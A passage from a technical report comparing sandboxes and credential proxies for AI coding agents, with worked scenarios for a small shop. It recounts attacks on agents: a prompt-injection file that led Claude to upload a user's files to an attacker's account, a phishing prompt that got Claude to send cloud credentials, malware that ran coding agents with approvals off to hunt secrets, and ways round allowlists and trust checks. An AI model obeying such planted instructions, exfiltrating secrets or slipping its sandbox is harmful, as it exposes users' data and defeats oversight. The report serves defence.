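Prasakis listed 22 sandboxes, including SideKernel, and looked for those that run microVMs locally on recent Macs and offer a terminal for coding agents. Six qualified, but one, VibeBox, did not work on either of two Macs. Prasakis tested the other five.

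The tests cover the three groups of difficulties that sandbox users mentioned most often in the survey. A product passes a test if it has a documented, built-in way to do the task, even an awkward one.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
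| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes earned the same total for different features. SideKernel gained points for copying and pasting and for reusing the Mac's Claude login. Docker Sandboxes was the only product that listed the sites an agent had contacted, and the only one with a store for the user's other secrets. SideKernel can block all traffic except the connection to Claude, but it was the only one of the five that could not allow other chosen sites while blocking the rest. This limit may matter more than pasting images if the agent needs access to only one package registry.

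In one test, all five failed to notify a program in the guest that a shared file it was watching had been edited on the Mac. Tools that rerun tests after every edit may therefore miss Ines's own edits.

The tests check for features related to usability and include no attempts to break out of a sandbox, so the results do not rank the products by security. Prasakis states that SideKernel has had no formal security review and that the argument for its security is based on its architecture.

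Prasakis was also SideKernel's developer and only evaluator, and used the test results to improve it during the project. Fixed pass criteria reduce bias in scoring the tests, but not in choosing them. The total gives every test equal weight, so pasting a screenshot counts as much as restricting the network.

Prasakis seems to have scored the competitors too generously on the test for bringing in an outside file. To pass, a product must let the user do this without running a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM all require such a command, yet Prasakis marked them as passing. Under a strict reading, their scores would be 18, 11 and 11. This hardly affects the conclusion that two products had many more of the tested features than the other three, but it makes the tie for first place less meaningful.

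*Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* (Sekaran and Selajev) explains that each Docker sandbox has a private Docker service as well as its own kernel. An agent can therefore build and run containers without access to the host's Docker service. The tests did not cover this feature.

### Choosing between kinds of virtual machine

MicroVMs are small because they emulate little of an ordinary computer's hardware. Full virtual machines emulate much more of it and can run a complete desktop. Windows Sandbox is a disposable Windows desktop with its own kernel. A cloud PC is a Windows desktop on a provider's servers, so an agent can use it without running code on the workstation.

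| | Memory | Start-up | Native applications | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVM | About 3 MB for Firecracker's monitor, plus the guest's own memory | About 125 milliseconds for Firecracker to boot | Mostly Linux command-line tools | Depends on the product; SideKernel keeps what the user saves |
| Full virtual machine | Usually a share set aside for the guest | About 6.5 seconds in one server test | Those of the installed operating system | Everything, unless someone reverts it |
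| Windows Sandbox | Changes with demand | No measured figure | Windows programs, after installation inside it | Nothing after the user closes it |
| Cloud PC | Little on the workstation | No measured figure | Windows programs | Depends on how the organization manages it |

The Firecracker figures come from *The Computer System Trail* (2026). The 3 MB covers only the monitor process, so it is little help in estimating how much memory a guest with a browser and a database would need. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured the 6.5-second start-up time. Neither paper tested a desktop product, and they used different systems, so the two start-up times are not directly comparable. Prasakis did not measure SideKernel's memory use or start-up time.

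Booting is also only part of the wait. *Readie* (2026) found that fresh sandboxes took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds to load the Python packages that agents' code required, even with the packages already on disk. More than half of that time went on compiling the packages into a form that Python can run, which a faster hypervisor would not speed up much. Ines can avoid repeating the wait by keeping one guest open while she works.

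The need to run native applications may determine the choice of virtual machine, regardless of speed. SideKernel's guest runs Linux, so it is unsuitable for testing macOS apps, and some Mac terminal commands do not work in it. A full macOS guest avoids these problems but uses far more resources.

Windows Sandbox is suited to trying a Windows program once. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox architecture* describes how it saves space by sharing the host's unchanging Windows system files. Microsoft's *Common questions about Windows Sandbox* says it also uses resources more efficiently than a full virtual machine. But Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox* warns that users have to install any applications they need inside it, and that it connects to the network by default. Since closing it discards everything, Ines would have to set up her programming tools each time or write a script to do so. It is therefore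 a poor choice for a coding agent she uses every day, although a clean start is useful for opening one suspicious project.

### Moving the agent to a remote computer

Running the agent on a remote computer keeps it away from the workstation's disk and the kernel that Ines and Karl share. Microsoft sells cloud PCs for this purpose as Windows 365 for Agents. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes control of one, the damage stays within a disposable cloud instance. Microsoft's *Cloud PC agent pools* explains that agents take a PC from a shared pool when they need one and return it afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows*, an organization can prepare capacity in advance. This should shorten the wait for a PC. Anyone using a pool should check whether files and logins are cleared before the next agent gets the same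 PC.

Docker also offers hosted microVMs. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes how developers can use the same commands on a laptop and in the cloud, and move work between the two.

Cowork sessions also now run in the cloud by default. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to users' complaints about the local virtual machine, not to security. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg, who explained that users disliked that the virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and reduced performance, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

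Each cloud session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Some existing installations still run sessions locally. Anthropic also keeps the local virtual machine for organizations that send model requests through their own provider, often because they can't send data through Anthropic's services.

A remote agent may still be able to reach the workstation. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local folders, local MCP servers, the Chrome browser and computer use among the things a cloud session can reach while the desktop app is open and connected. Closing the app cuts off all of them. To get the full isolation of a remote machine, Karl can upload the invoices and leave the app closed.

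The drawback is that his files go to another company's servers. The provider of a commercial model already receives anything the agent reads, so for Cowork the difference is smaller than it seems. But an uploaded folder may contain many documents that the agent never needs to open. Ines has an easier choice because the shop's source code is already on a hosting site, and a remote agent can download its own copy.

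### When the valuable data is inside the guest

A virtual machine protects the files and accounts that people keep outside it. If a user mounts their whole Documents folder in the virtual machine so that an agent can sort invoices, the agent can read the payroll records in that folder and delete them from the host's disk without escaping the virtual machine. It can also read and delete messages in any email account the user logs in to there.

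Data in the guest can also leave through a connection the product needs. In one case an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a file in a user's mounted folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's network rules allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. The attack did not breach the virtual machine. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting requests that carry any key other than the one it issued for the session.

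Ines has the same problem with the shop's source code, which she has to mount so the agent can work on it. A backup on the hosting site would let her recover deleted files, but it wouldn't undo a leak.

The agent's changes can also affect the host later. Suppose the agent rewrites the failing test in the mounted repository, and Ines runs it in her ordinary terminal. The test runs on the workstation with her full access, including to the SSH key that the virtual machine kept from the agent. She can avoid this by running the tests inside the guest and reading the changes before she runs any of the code outside it.

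## Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent in a virtual machine can't reach Ines's SSH key unless someone copies or mounts it there. But the agent still has to identify itself to the model provider with every request, and to upload a fix, it has to prove to the code-hosting site that Ines authorized it. She therefore has to decide what to give the agent instead of her own keys.

### How much the agent holds

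The published options differ mainly in how much of a secret ends up with the agent.

| What the agent holds | Example | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own secret | The agent runs in Ines's account and reads her SSH key | Whatever Ines can do with the key, until she replaces it |
| A copied secret | Ines pastes her service key into a virtual machine | The same, but only with the secrets she copied |
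| A short-lived token with narrow rights | A GitHub token that covers one repository and expires in a week | Change that repository until the token expires |
| No secret | A credential proxy adds the secret outside the sandbox | Nothing, from outside the sandbox |

The first row describes an agent without isolation. Running the agent under a separate account usually moves it to the second row, because it can no longer open Ines's per-user secrets and she has to copy in the ones it needs. Each copy gives the same access as the original, so if the agent leaks a key, she has to revoke it for all her other programs too. It is better to issue the agent its own key.

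The last two options work well together. Keeping the token in the proxy makes it hard to steal, and giving it narrow permissions limits what the agent can do with it.

### Starting with a clean environment

Environment variables may expose secrets that nobody meant to share with an agent. According to the developer's blog Arrange Act Assert, Claude Code's sandbox has a setting that blocks access to listed files and removes listed variables before each sandboxed shell command runs. The setting protects only the files and variables that Ines remembers to list. A new virtual machine contains none of her variables until somebody adds them, so a forgotten variable isn't exposed.

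Neither method removes secrets from the project folder. Docker Sandboxes has a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the repository, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the original is still readable inside the sandbox. That includes files that git ignores, such as a ".env" file with the database password.

Secrets in such files can leak without an attack. Docker cites a report by GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed secrets, which found that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub code as a whole. Docker attributes this to agents opening a settings file to learn what a key is called, which puts the key itself into the text the model is working with. The key can then end up in a test file or a commit (a saved set of changes). This explanation is plausible, but the figure doesn't establish it, because people who code with AI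 may also write more programs that need keys.

### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose the agent has fixed the failing test in a Docker sandbox and wants to open a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept its changes. Docker's *Architecture* divides an authenticated request into six steps:

1. The agent prepares the request. Where the GitHub token should be, it has only a placeholder.
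2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches a proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks whether the network rules permit the destination.
4. The proxy looks up the matching token on the host.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub's response returns to the agent through the proxy, while the token stays on the host.

Somebody who steals the placeholder can't log in to GitHub with it, because only Ines's proxy can exchange it for the token.

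For step 5, the proxy has to read the request. A program normally encrypts its web traffic all the way to the service, so the proxy has to end that encrypted connection itself, insert the secret, and open a second one to the service. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, if the user doesn't set this up for a site in OpenShell, the company's agent software, the placeholder passes through unchanged. The login then fails, but the secret doesn't leak.

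Docker still stores the real token on the host. Its *Manage credentials* page explains that it uses the system's keychain on macOS and Windows, and on Linux where the desktop provides one. On other Linux machines it uses an ordinary file that any program running as Ines can read. She can avoid a stored copy by having the proxy fetch the token from a password manager. Docker then keeps the token for 55 minutes by default, but can be set to fetch it again for every use.

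### Three credential proxies compared

SideKernel's proxy is the simplest of the three, because it supplies only the login for Claude. If Ines has already logged in on her Mac, SideKernel uses that login and keeps it outside the sandbox. If she logs in for the first time inside the sandbox, the credential is there briefly, until SideKernel copies it to the macOS keychain and deletes it from the sandbox. Prasakis notes this exception in a footnote.

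Claude can't do anything before that first login, but other code in the guest, such as a tampered tool from a saved image, might copy the credential before SideKernel deletes it. Logging in on the Mac first avoids this problem. In either case, the Mac and the sandbox share one login, so Ines probably can't cancel the sandbox's access without also logging herself out.

OpenShell handles credentials for many services. Its control program, the gateway, stores them, and a supervisor adds them to requests. The supervisor can replace placeholders in a request's headers (the lines that accompany its content) or web address with credentials. If it can't match a placeholder to a credential, it rejects the request.

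Where OpenShell's supervisor runs matters because it handles the real secrets. In June 2026, NVIDIA described it as running inside every sandbox workload and starting the agent as a restricted process. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement in version 0.1.2, where the supervisor and the agent run separately, for instance in two containers. Running them separately is safer, because an agent that gains full control of a container it shares with the supervisor may be able to take the secrets. OpenShell users should check which arrangement their version has.

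Docker's proxy supports the main model providers, GitHub, and other services that the user adds. Real tokens can still enter the sandbox. Docker doesn't support proxy-managed web logins for third-party agents, so if Ines logs in to one inside the sandbox, the real token stays there. The people who package an agent for Docker can also choose to pass real tokens through to the sandbox.

| | SideKernel | OpenShell | Docker Sandboxes |
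|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets it supplies | Claude login | Those for many web services | Those for model providers, GitHub and services the user adds |
| Where it keeps them | macOS keychain | OpenShell gateway | System keychain, or a file on some Linux machines |
| When a real secret may enter the sandbox | Briefly, during a first login there | Not in normal use | During some logins there |
| Requests that can receive a secret | Those to Claude | Any permitted request the proxy can read, as of May 2026 | Those to the sites listed for that secret |

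The issue in the last row could be serious. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed per-site restrictions on credentials as future work. If Ines permitted both GitHub and a site that turned out to be malicious, a misdirected agent might get the proxy to send her GitHub token to the malicious one. Until NVIDIA adds these restrictions, users should permit only sites they would trust with every secret in the sandbox.

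Docker ties each secret to a list of sites, but by default it makes a service's secret available to all new sandboxes. If Ines opens a stranger's project in one sandbox and the shop's code in another, both agents could use the same GitHub token. She can assign the token to one sandbox instead.

### Claude Cowork's session token

The user's own credentials stay in the host's keychain. For each session, Anthropic gives Claude Cowork's virtual machine a separate token with reduced rights, which can be cancelled without cancelling the user's login.

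If Karl's agent misbehaves, this makes it possible to end the agent's session without logging Karl out. A thief who copied the token would get only its reduced rights, and only until somebody cancelled it. SideKernel's shared login keeps the credential out of the guest more strictly, but it offers no way to cut off the agent separately.

Keeping credentials in the host's keychain protects them from code in the guest, but less so from local MCP servers, which Cowork now runs on the host.

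Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, with the user's permissions. It suggests the answer may be a mix of the two.

### A signing key for the agent

Developers can sign their commits so that others can check who made them. If an agent signs with a developer's key, nobody can tell its commits from the developer's. *Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, 2026) describes a setup that gives the agent its own signing key and limits it to one GitHub repository.

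GitHub lets people register an SSH key for logging in, for signing, or for both. Lee registers the agent's key for signing only, so it gives no access to repositories. If Lee had also registered it for logging in, the agent could have reached every repository in the account. Instead, the agent uses a GitHub token that covers only the chosen repository and expires on a set date. The token lets the agent change code, issues and pull requests, but only read the results of automated tests.

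The setup also has to keep Lee's usual key away from the AI agent. SSH users often run an SSH agent, a small non-AI program that holds unlocked keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. Docker Sandboxes connects the user's SSH agent to the sandbox by default, so Lee starts a second SSH agent that holds only the AI agent's signing key and connects that instead. Lee also stores the GitHub token separately for each sandbox that needs it, and warns against Docker's suggestion of storing the user's general GitHub token for all sandboxes.

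As a test, Lee asked Claude to edit a file and open a pull request. Claude finished in 30 seconds, and the commit carried the agent's signature and the author name "Micah Lee (agent)". Lee's sandboxes all use the same signing key, and any process in them can request a signature. The signature therefore distinguishes the sandboxes' commits from Lee's own, but it doesn't show which sandbox a commit came from or prove that Claude wrote it.

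### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the agent had access to a powerful credential. An employee received a malicious prompt in an email that looked like a colleague asking for help, and pasted the prompt into Claude Code. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send out the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs.

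The result comes from one prompt and one deceived employee, so we can't use it to estimate how often phishing would succeed in general. This attack did work almost every time once somebody had pasted the text.

Anthropic's defences in the model rely on the user's intent, so they can catch an instruction hidden in a web page because the user never asked for it. In this case the user supplied the instruction, so a classifier (a model that flags suspicious actions) had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same with the same script. That is a little generous to Claude, since a careful contractor might have asked why a set-up task required sending credentials outside the company, but a company can't rely on every contractor being careful.

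File and network limits work regardless of who wrote the instruction. Either hiding the credentials folder or blocking unknown addresses would have stopped this attack. But even with the folder hidden, the agent can read the same key if it is also in an environment variable, and an attacker can get data out despite the network block if they can receive it through an approved service, as happened with Cowork.

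A credential proxy could make the file unnecessary, but Amazon's credentials are harder to proxy than most. Amazon's tools use the secret key to compute a signature for each request and don't send the key itself. If the tools have only a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't fix it by swapping in the real key. The proxy would have to sign the request itself, and Docker's list of built-in services has no entry for Amazon's cloud. It is often easier to give the agent temporary credentials with narrow rights.

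The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. Staff posted it on Slack for discussion, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. Staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A package that used installed agents

Software can also misuse an agent without deceiving its user. On 26 August 2025, somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool with about four million downloads a week. According to Docker, which drew on an analysis by the security firm StepSecurity, a script ran automatically when a developer installed one of these versions on macOS or Linux.

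The script searched for secrets itself and also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one of these coding agents, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and had it look for files likely to contain secrets. The script then published what it had collected in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The attackers also used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, which exposed further secrets. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 repositories, and more than 1,100 of the secrets still worked when it analysed them.

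Docker argues that the agent's search would have found nothing inside one of its sandboxes. That is mostly right if Ines installs the package in the sandbox, though the search could still find a ".env" file in the project. The argument doesn't hold if she installs it in her ordinary terminal, because the script would run with her full access and any agent it started would also run outside the sandbox.

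The attackers didn't strictly need the agents, because any program in the victim's account could read the same files. Installing unfamiliar packages inside the sandbox and moving her keys out of plain files would therefore protect Ines more than removing Claude Code.

### Using a secret without holding it

A credential proxy protects the secret, but the agent can still misuse the account that the secret opens. If PocketOS had stored its hosting token in a proxy and let the agent contact the hosting provider, the agent could have sent the same deletion command with a placeholder, and the proxy would have replaced the placeholder with the token.

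Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* notes that an agent without the GitHub token can still open pull requests, create issues and post comments just as the user would. Colleagues will see these under Ines's name. Airlock uses hardware protection to separate the supervisor from the agent, but Abdollahi and colleagues still exclude the misuse of authorized services from its guarantees.

SSH keys have the same weakness. If Ines's SSH agent holds her usual key, any process in a Docker sandbox can request a login through it. The process can't copy the key, but it could use it to log in to the shop's server if the network rules allow the connection. Ines meant to bar the AI agent from using that key, but Docker's default settings would allow it. Keeping the key in a security chip also prevents copying, but doesn't by itself prevent this kind of use.

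The agent can sometimes recover the secret. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a service may accidentally return a credential in its response, for example by repeating the headers it received. With Docker's experimental custom secrets, the proxy also replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved site, including in the content. If the agent saved a document containing the placeholder on that site, the document could then contain the real secret. Docker recommends its ordinary stored secrets wherever they work. For those, the proxy overwrites only the authentication header.

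### Narrow rights, short lifetimes and approval

Narrowing a token's rights is the most direct way to limit misuse. An agent with Lee's token can damage one repository, but it can't delete a database or access the account's other projects. If a service doesn't offer narrow tokens, the proxy can sometimes impose the limits instead. OpenShell can let an agent read from a site but not write to it, or block deletion requests. Its built-in GitHub profile allows reading and writing through GitHub's API, so a user who wants tighter limits has to create a stricter version.

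Short-lived credentials protect better against theft than against misuse. OpenShell's gateway can keep a long-lived secret from the agent and use it to obtain short-lived tokens for the agent's requests. A stolen token soon stops working, and the proxy refuses expired ones. But the gateway also renews tokens automatically, and Docker's proxy can fetch a new one whenever its copy expires. A misdirected agent therefore keeps its access until somebody detaches the credential or shuts down the sandbox. Ines should do one of these when the task ends rather than waiting for a token to expire.

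The third reply is to require a person's approval for particular actions. Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal combine approval with narrow rights and short-lived credentials in their work on an agent that manages cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), they argue that human review is right for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. The evidence that people stop reading frequent prompts also supports limiting approval to a few actions, because a person who sees two requests a week will probably read both.

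Mehta and Agarwal also warn that an agent may bypass any control within its reach, so it helps if the remote service requires the approval. The code-hosting site can require a colleague to accept a pull request before the changes reach the shop's main code. Many banks ask customers to confirm a payment on their phone, which would protect Karl even if an agent were using his logged-in browser.

A sensible arrangement for Ines is a token for the shop's repository, held by a proxy and assigned to one sandbox, with her own SSH key disconnected. Karl has a harder problem if his agent collects invoices from his mailbox. Even a read-only token would let it read all his messages, including those with password-reset links for other sites. He would do better to have suppliers send invoices to a separate mailbox and give the agent access only to that one.

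## Limiting shared folders and network access

Even if Ines keeps every key out of the sandbox, her agent still needs a folder to work in and a connection to the model, though she can limit both.

### How a gap in one limit weakens the other

The more an agent can read, the more a careless network rule can expose. Careless file rules can also undo network limits, because some files contain commands that run later. For example, Ines's terminal runs a startup file each time she opens a window. If a sandboxed command can add a line to that file, the line will run outside the sandbox when she next opens one, with her full access and an unrestricted connection. That line could leak data even if the agent has no internet access.

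Anthropic gives the same warning about system configuration folders and the folders where the terminal looks for programs. It adds that a different user may run the altered file. On the shop's workstation, an altered program in a folder both people use could run under Karl's account and read his payroll records.

Ines should therefore check what the agent can read before she allows a new website, and which programs use the files in another folder before she makes it writable.

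### Read-only, read-write and no-delete folders

Anthropic offers three modes for the folders that users share with Claude Cowork.

| Mode | What the agent can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | It can leak them. |
| Read-write without deletion | Read, create and change files | It can leak them or overwrite their contents. |
| Read-write | Read, create, change and delete files | It can leak, overwrite or delete them. |

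In no-delete mode, an agent that can overwrite an invoice can still erase its contents, and Karl would need a backup to recover them. The mode may also interfere with sorting, since moving a file to another folder removes it from the first.

Karl would do better with two folders, a read-only one for the original invoices and an empty writable one for the sorted copies. Anthropic gives a similar example for companies, with a writable folder for the user's own work and a read-only folder of shared reference material.

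A read-only setting may not cover every tool in a product. In the version of Claude Desktop for companies that supply their own model provider, marking a home folder as read-only prevents changes in Cowork but not in the app's coding sessions. File permissions can also be lost when files are shared with a virtual machine. Prasakis found that Microsandbox and SmolVM did not preserve them, so people who mark a file as read-only before sharing it should check whether it is still read-only inside the virtual machine.

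### What sharing a top-level folder exposes

A permission on a folder normally covers everything beneath it, including files added later. In Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues define each rule this way. If Ines shares her home folder with the agent today and saves a new cloud key there next month, the agent can read the key without her approving it.

Users can easily share a top-level folder by accident. SideKernel automatically gives the virtual machine read and write access to the terminal's current folder. Prasakis defends this default by arguing that users expect it, because Claude Code also works in the current folder when it runs on the host. The default is reasonable when Ines starts SideKernel from the shop's repository. But a new terminal window usually opens in the home folder, and if she starts SideKernel there, the virtual machine can access everything in that folder, including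 her SSH key.

Administrators can limit such mistakes in some products. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a list that restricts which folders employees can share files from with Claude. Without a list, employees can share any folder they can open, while an empty list stops them from sharing any. Anthropic advises administrators to list working folders rather than the home folder, because Claude can read every listed folder, whatever its mode, and the home folder holds SSH keys and startup files.

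The folder list doesn't confine shell commands in the app's coding sessions. A separate sandbox does, but it is missing on Windows, so shell commands there can reach files outside the listed folders.

### Why links come before path checks

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file or folder. Programs that open the link normally get whatever it points to.

Suppose Karl shares a folder called Invoices with an agent. The folder contains an old link called Archive, which points to another folder that also contains payroll records. The agent asks to open a file in Invoices/Archive. A check that looks only at the text of the path allows the request because the path begins with Invoices. The operating system then follows the link and opens a payroll record.

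To prevent this, the software has to resolve the path before comparing it with the shared folder. It follows every link and every "..", which means "go up one folder", until it has the file's real location. Anthropic specifically notes that this order is easy to get wrong, and its folder list for companies uses the resolved path.

With a virtual machine, where the link leads also depends on whether the guest or the host follows it. A program in the guest looks for the target in the guest's file tree, which normally doesn't contain the payroll folder. In local sessions, Cowork's built-in file tools run on the host, where the same link leads to the real payroll records.

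The link might also change after the check but before the file opens. Abdollahi and colleagues reduce this risk in Airlock by having one program, outside the agent's virtual machine, resolve the path and open the file. The program doesn't follow links out of the shared folder, and it fixes the agent's rights to a file when it opens the file.

### Project settings as untrusted input

A project folder can contain both source code and settings for the agent's harness. Teams use these settings to share hooks, permission rules and other preferences. But if Ines downloads a stranger's repository, the stranger wrote the settings, and some of them can start programs. Claude Code therefore asks whether she trusts a folder before it works there.

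Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them let code run before the user had consented, because Claude Code processed input from the project folder before the user had said whether they trusted it. Anthropic fixed these three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs the project's settings.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* describes one such flaw, which let a project's code run too early until Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes another, which could leak the user's keys for Anthropic's service and was fixed in version 2.0.65.

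Related flaws appeared later. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to ask the trust question. Rapid7 describes a flaw in versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, which used unchecked data from the repository to decide whether the user already trusted that repository. Waiting for the user's answer would not have fixed this second flaw, because the program skipped the question. The software must also not treat a folder's own data as evidence that the folder is safe.

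Anthropic recommends treating a newly opened project and its configuration like a request from the internet. A repository that a user downloaded a minute ago is as likely to be malicious as the site it came from, even though it is now on the user's own disk.

In May 2026, Anthropic documented that Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from all its settings files, so a project can add folders to the user's own list. If Ines answers yes to the trust question for a stranger's project, she may therefore loosen her sandbox as well as allow the project's hooks. She should read the project's settings first, or open it in a virtual machine that holds nothing valuable.

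### One request through a proxy

An egress allowlist is the list of network destinations that a sandbox may contact. Suppose the shop's test fails because a library is missing, and the agent tries to download it in Claude Code's sandbox. The request goes through these steps:

1. The package manager tries to connect to the package registry. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, only a local connection to a proxy outside it.
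2. The package manager gives the proxy the registry's host name.
3. The proxy looks for that name on the allowlist. If it is missing, Claude Code asks Ines, who can refuse, allow the connection once or add the name permanently.
4. If the answer is yes, the proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions.
5. The package manager and the registry encrypt their exchange, so the proxy can't see which library the package manager requests or what else it sends.

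The allowlist works only because step 1 leaves no other route. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex lacked this protection. Anthropic's settings reference for Claude Desktop likewise warns that a proxy address "sets a route" and does not control access. Cowork controls access with a separate list of permitted hosts. If Cowork's virtual machine can't download the file that tells it which proxy to use, it connects directly, without a warning, until its next start. Companies that rely on the proxy therefore also need to block direct connections on their own network.

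The allowlist for Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't limit the built-in web-fetching tool, so Ines has to set a separate permission rule for that.

Another weakness is that the host name in step 2 comes from a program the agent controls. Anthropic warns that techniques such as domain fronting can use a permitted name to reach a different host, and the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic to check. Users who need stronger protection can supply a proxy that decrypts traffic, but that proxy can read everything the agent sends, including any passwords, so it also needs protecting.

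Even looking up a host name sends a message out, and the name itself can carry data. In Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues send these lookups and the agent's other traffic through the supervisor outside the agent's virtual machine.

### Destination, account and operation

A request's destination, such as GitHub, doesn't show whose account the request will use or what it will do there. A proxy can also check the account and the action, but it usually has to read the request to do so, and it needs rules written for that service.

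| What the proxy checks | Documented example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Claude Code's sandbox compares the host name with a list. | An upload to a stranger's account on a permitted site |
| Account | Cowork accepts only the session's own token for Anthropic's service. | Anything that the token permits |
| Operation | Claude Code on the web checks which branch an upload would change. | Harmful code on the permitted branch |

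Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, combines all three for git. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. Anthropic says the proxy verifies this credential and checks the repository and branch before it adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A misdirected agent can't use this route to upload the shop's code to someone else's repository.

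The supervisor in Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock uses a cruder check on operations. It looks at the destination and the HTTP method, a label in each web request that distinguishes reading from sending or deleting. Allowing only reading prevents ordinary uploads and deletions, but a program can still leak data by putting it into the address it asks to read, because whoever runs the site will receive that address.

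The extra checks take more work than a list of host names, which applies to any service. The git proxy, for example, had to be written specifically for git. It makes sense to start with the few services where the agent can upload data or change something important.

### The Cowork data leak

In the Cowork leak, Claude could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account because the network rules checked only the destination. The address that Cowork uses to reach the model also accepts file uploads from any customer with a valid key. The security firm PromptArmor discovered the problem, and Willison described it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January 2026.

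Anthropic added the check on the session's own token using a proxy in the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere for the agent.

Anthropic placed this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. But a proxy on the host could presumably recognize the virtual machine's traffic too, and it would be harder to tamper with if an agent gained root access in the guest. For Cowork's cloud sessions, Anthropic now sends all traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass.

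Since the incident, Anthropic has regarded each allowlist entry as granting access to every function available at that address. Before, it had treated an entry as a destination that Claude could safely contact.

Many developers can't work without GitHub, but the attackers who published malicious versions of Nx used it to publish the secrets they stole. Python's main package registry uses different host names for uploads and downloads, so an allowlist can permit downloads alone. The main JavaScript registry uses the same host name for both, so an allowlist based on host names can't separate them.

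SideKernel's network switch needs a similar check, because it leaves open the connection to Anthropic's service, which was the destination in the Cowork leak. The switch would stop the same kind of upload only if SideKernel's credential proxy rejects or replaces a key that the agent supplies.

### Custom proxies and standard components

Anthropic advises being wary of homemade components, and its main example is the allowlist proxy. The company reasons that standard components such as hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have survived years of attacks by capable adversaries, while a new proxy has not.

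This is good advice for choosing a sandbox, but the Cowork leak is an odd example because the proxy followed its rule correctly. The mistake was in the rule, which checked host names, so a mature proxy with the same list would also have allowed the upload. Ines could make the same mistake with the best-tested proxy by allowing a whole file-sharing site.

Standard components fail too. The later escape from Cowork's local virtual machine began with a flaw in Linux, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite published vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. In response, they move the controls into a separate virtual machine, which takes about 12,600 lines of new code. This design may well be better, but by Anthropic's reasoning, reviewers should examine the new code first.

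Custom components are hard to avoid, because no standard component can identify which token belongs to a Cowork session. A developer can keep the custom component small and use established software for the rest.

### Local services and forwarded ports

A workstation can connect to itself, without sending traffic over the network, through a loopback address, usually called localhost. Developers run databases and test websites there, often without a password because other computers can't normally reach them.

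A sandboxed agent that can reach the host's loopback address may be able to use all of these services. For Ines, that could include a test database with copies of customers' orders. The traffic may bypass a web proxy, since programs often connect to local services directly. For instance, Anthropic states that Claude Code never sends local WebSocket connections through the user's proxy. The sandbox itself should therefore block local connections except to the services the task needs.

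Limits on an agent's access can also cover other devices on the office network. Anthropic blocks private and internal addresses in Cowork's cloud sessions, so an agent there can't directly reach a company's printers or file servers.

Forwarded ports carry the opposite risk, because they let programs on the host connect to a service in the guest. Prasakis compared how five products set them up:

- SideKernel forwards each new port automatically while the sandbox is running.
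- Docker Sandboxes forwards a port when the user runs a command on the host, also while the sandbox is running.
- Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru require the user to name the ports before the sandbox starts.

Prasakis considers the last method a drawback because developers may not know in advance which ports they will need, but it makes Ines decide which services to expose. With automatic forwarding, a misdirected agent can put a fake login page on her machine without asking. SideKernel uses the loopback address, which keeps other computers out, but every account on the workstation can normally connect to it, so Karl could open the page too.

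Browsers don't separate cookies by port. If Ines is logged in to a local control panel and then opens the agent's test website at the same loopback address, her browser may send the control panel's cookie to the agent's website. She can avoid this by using a separate browser profile for anything the agent serves.

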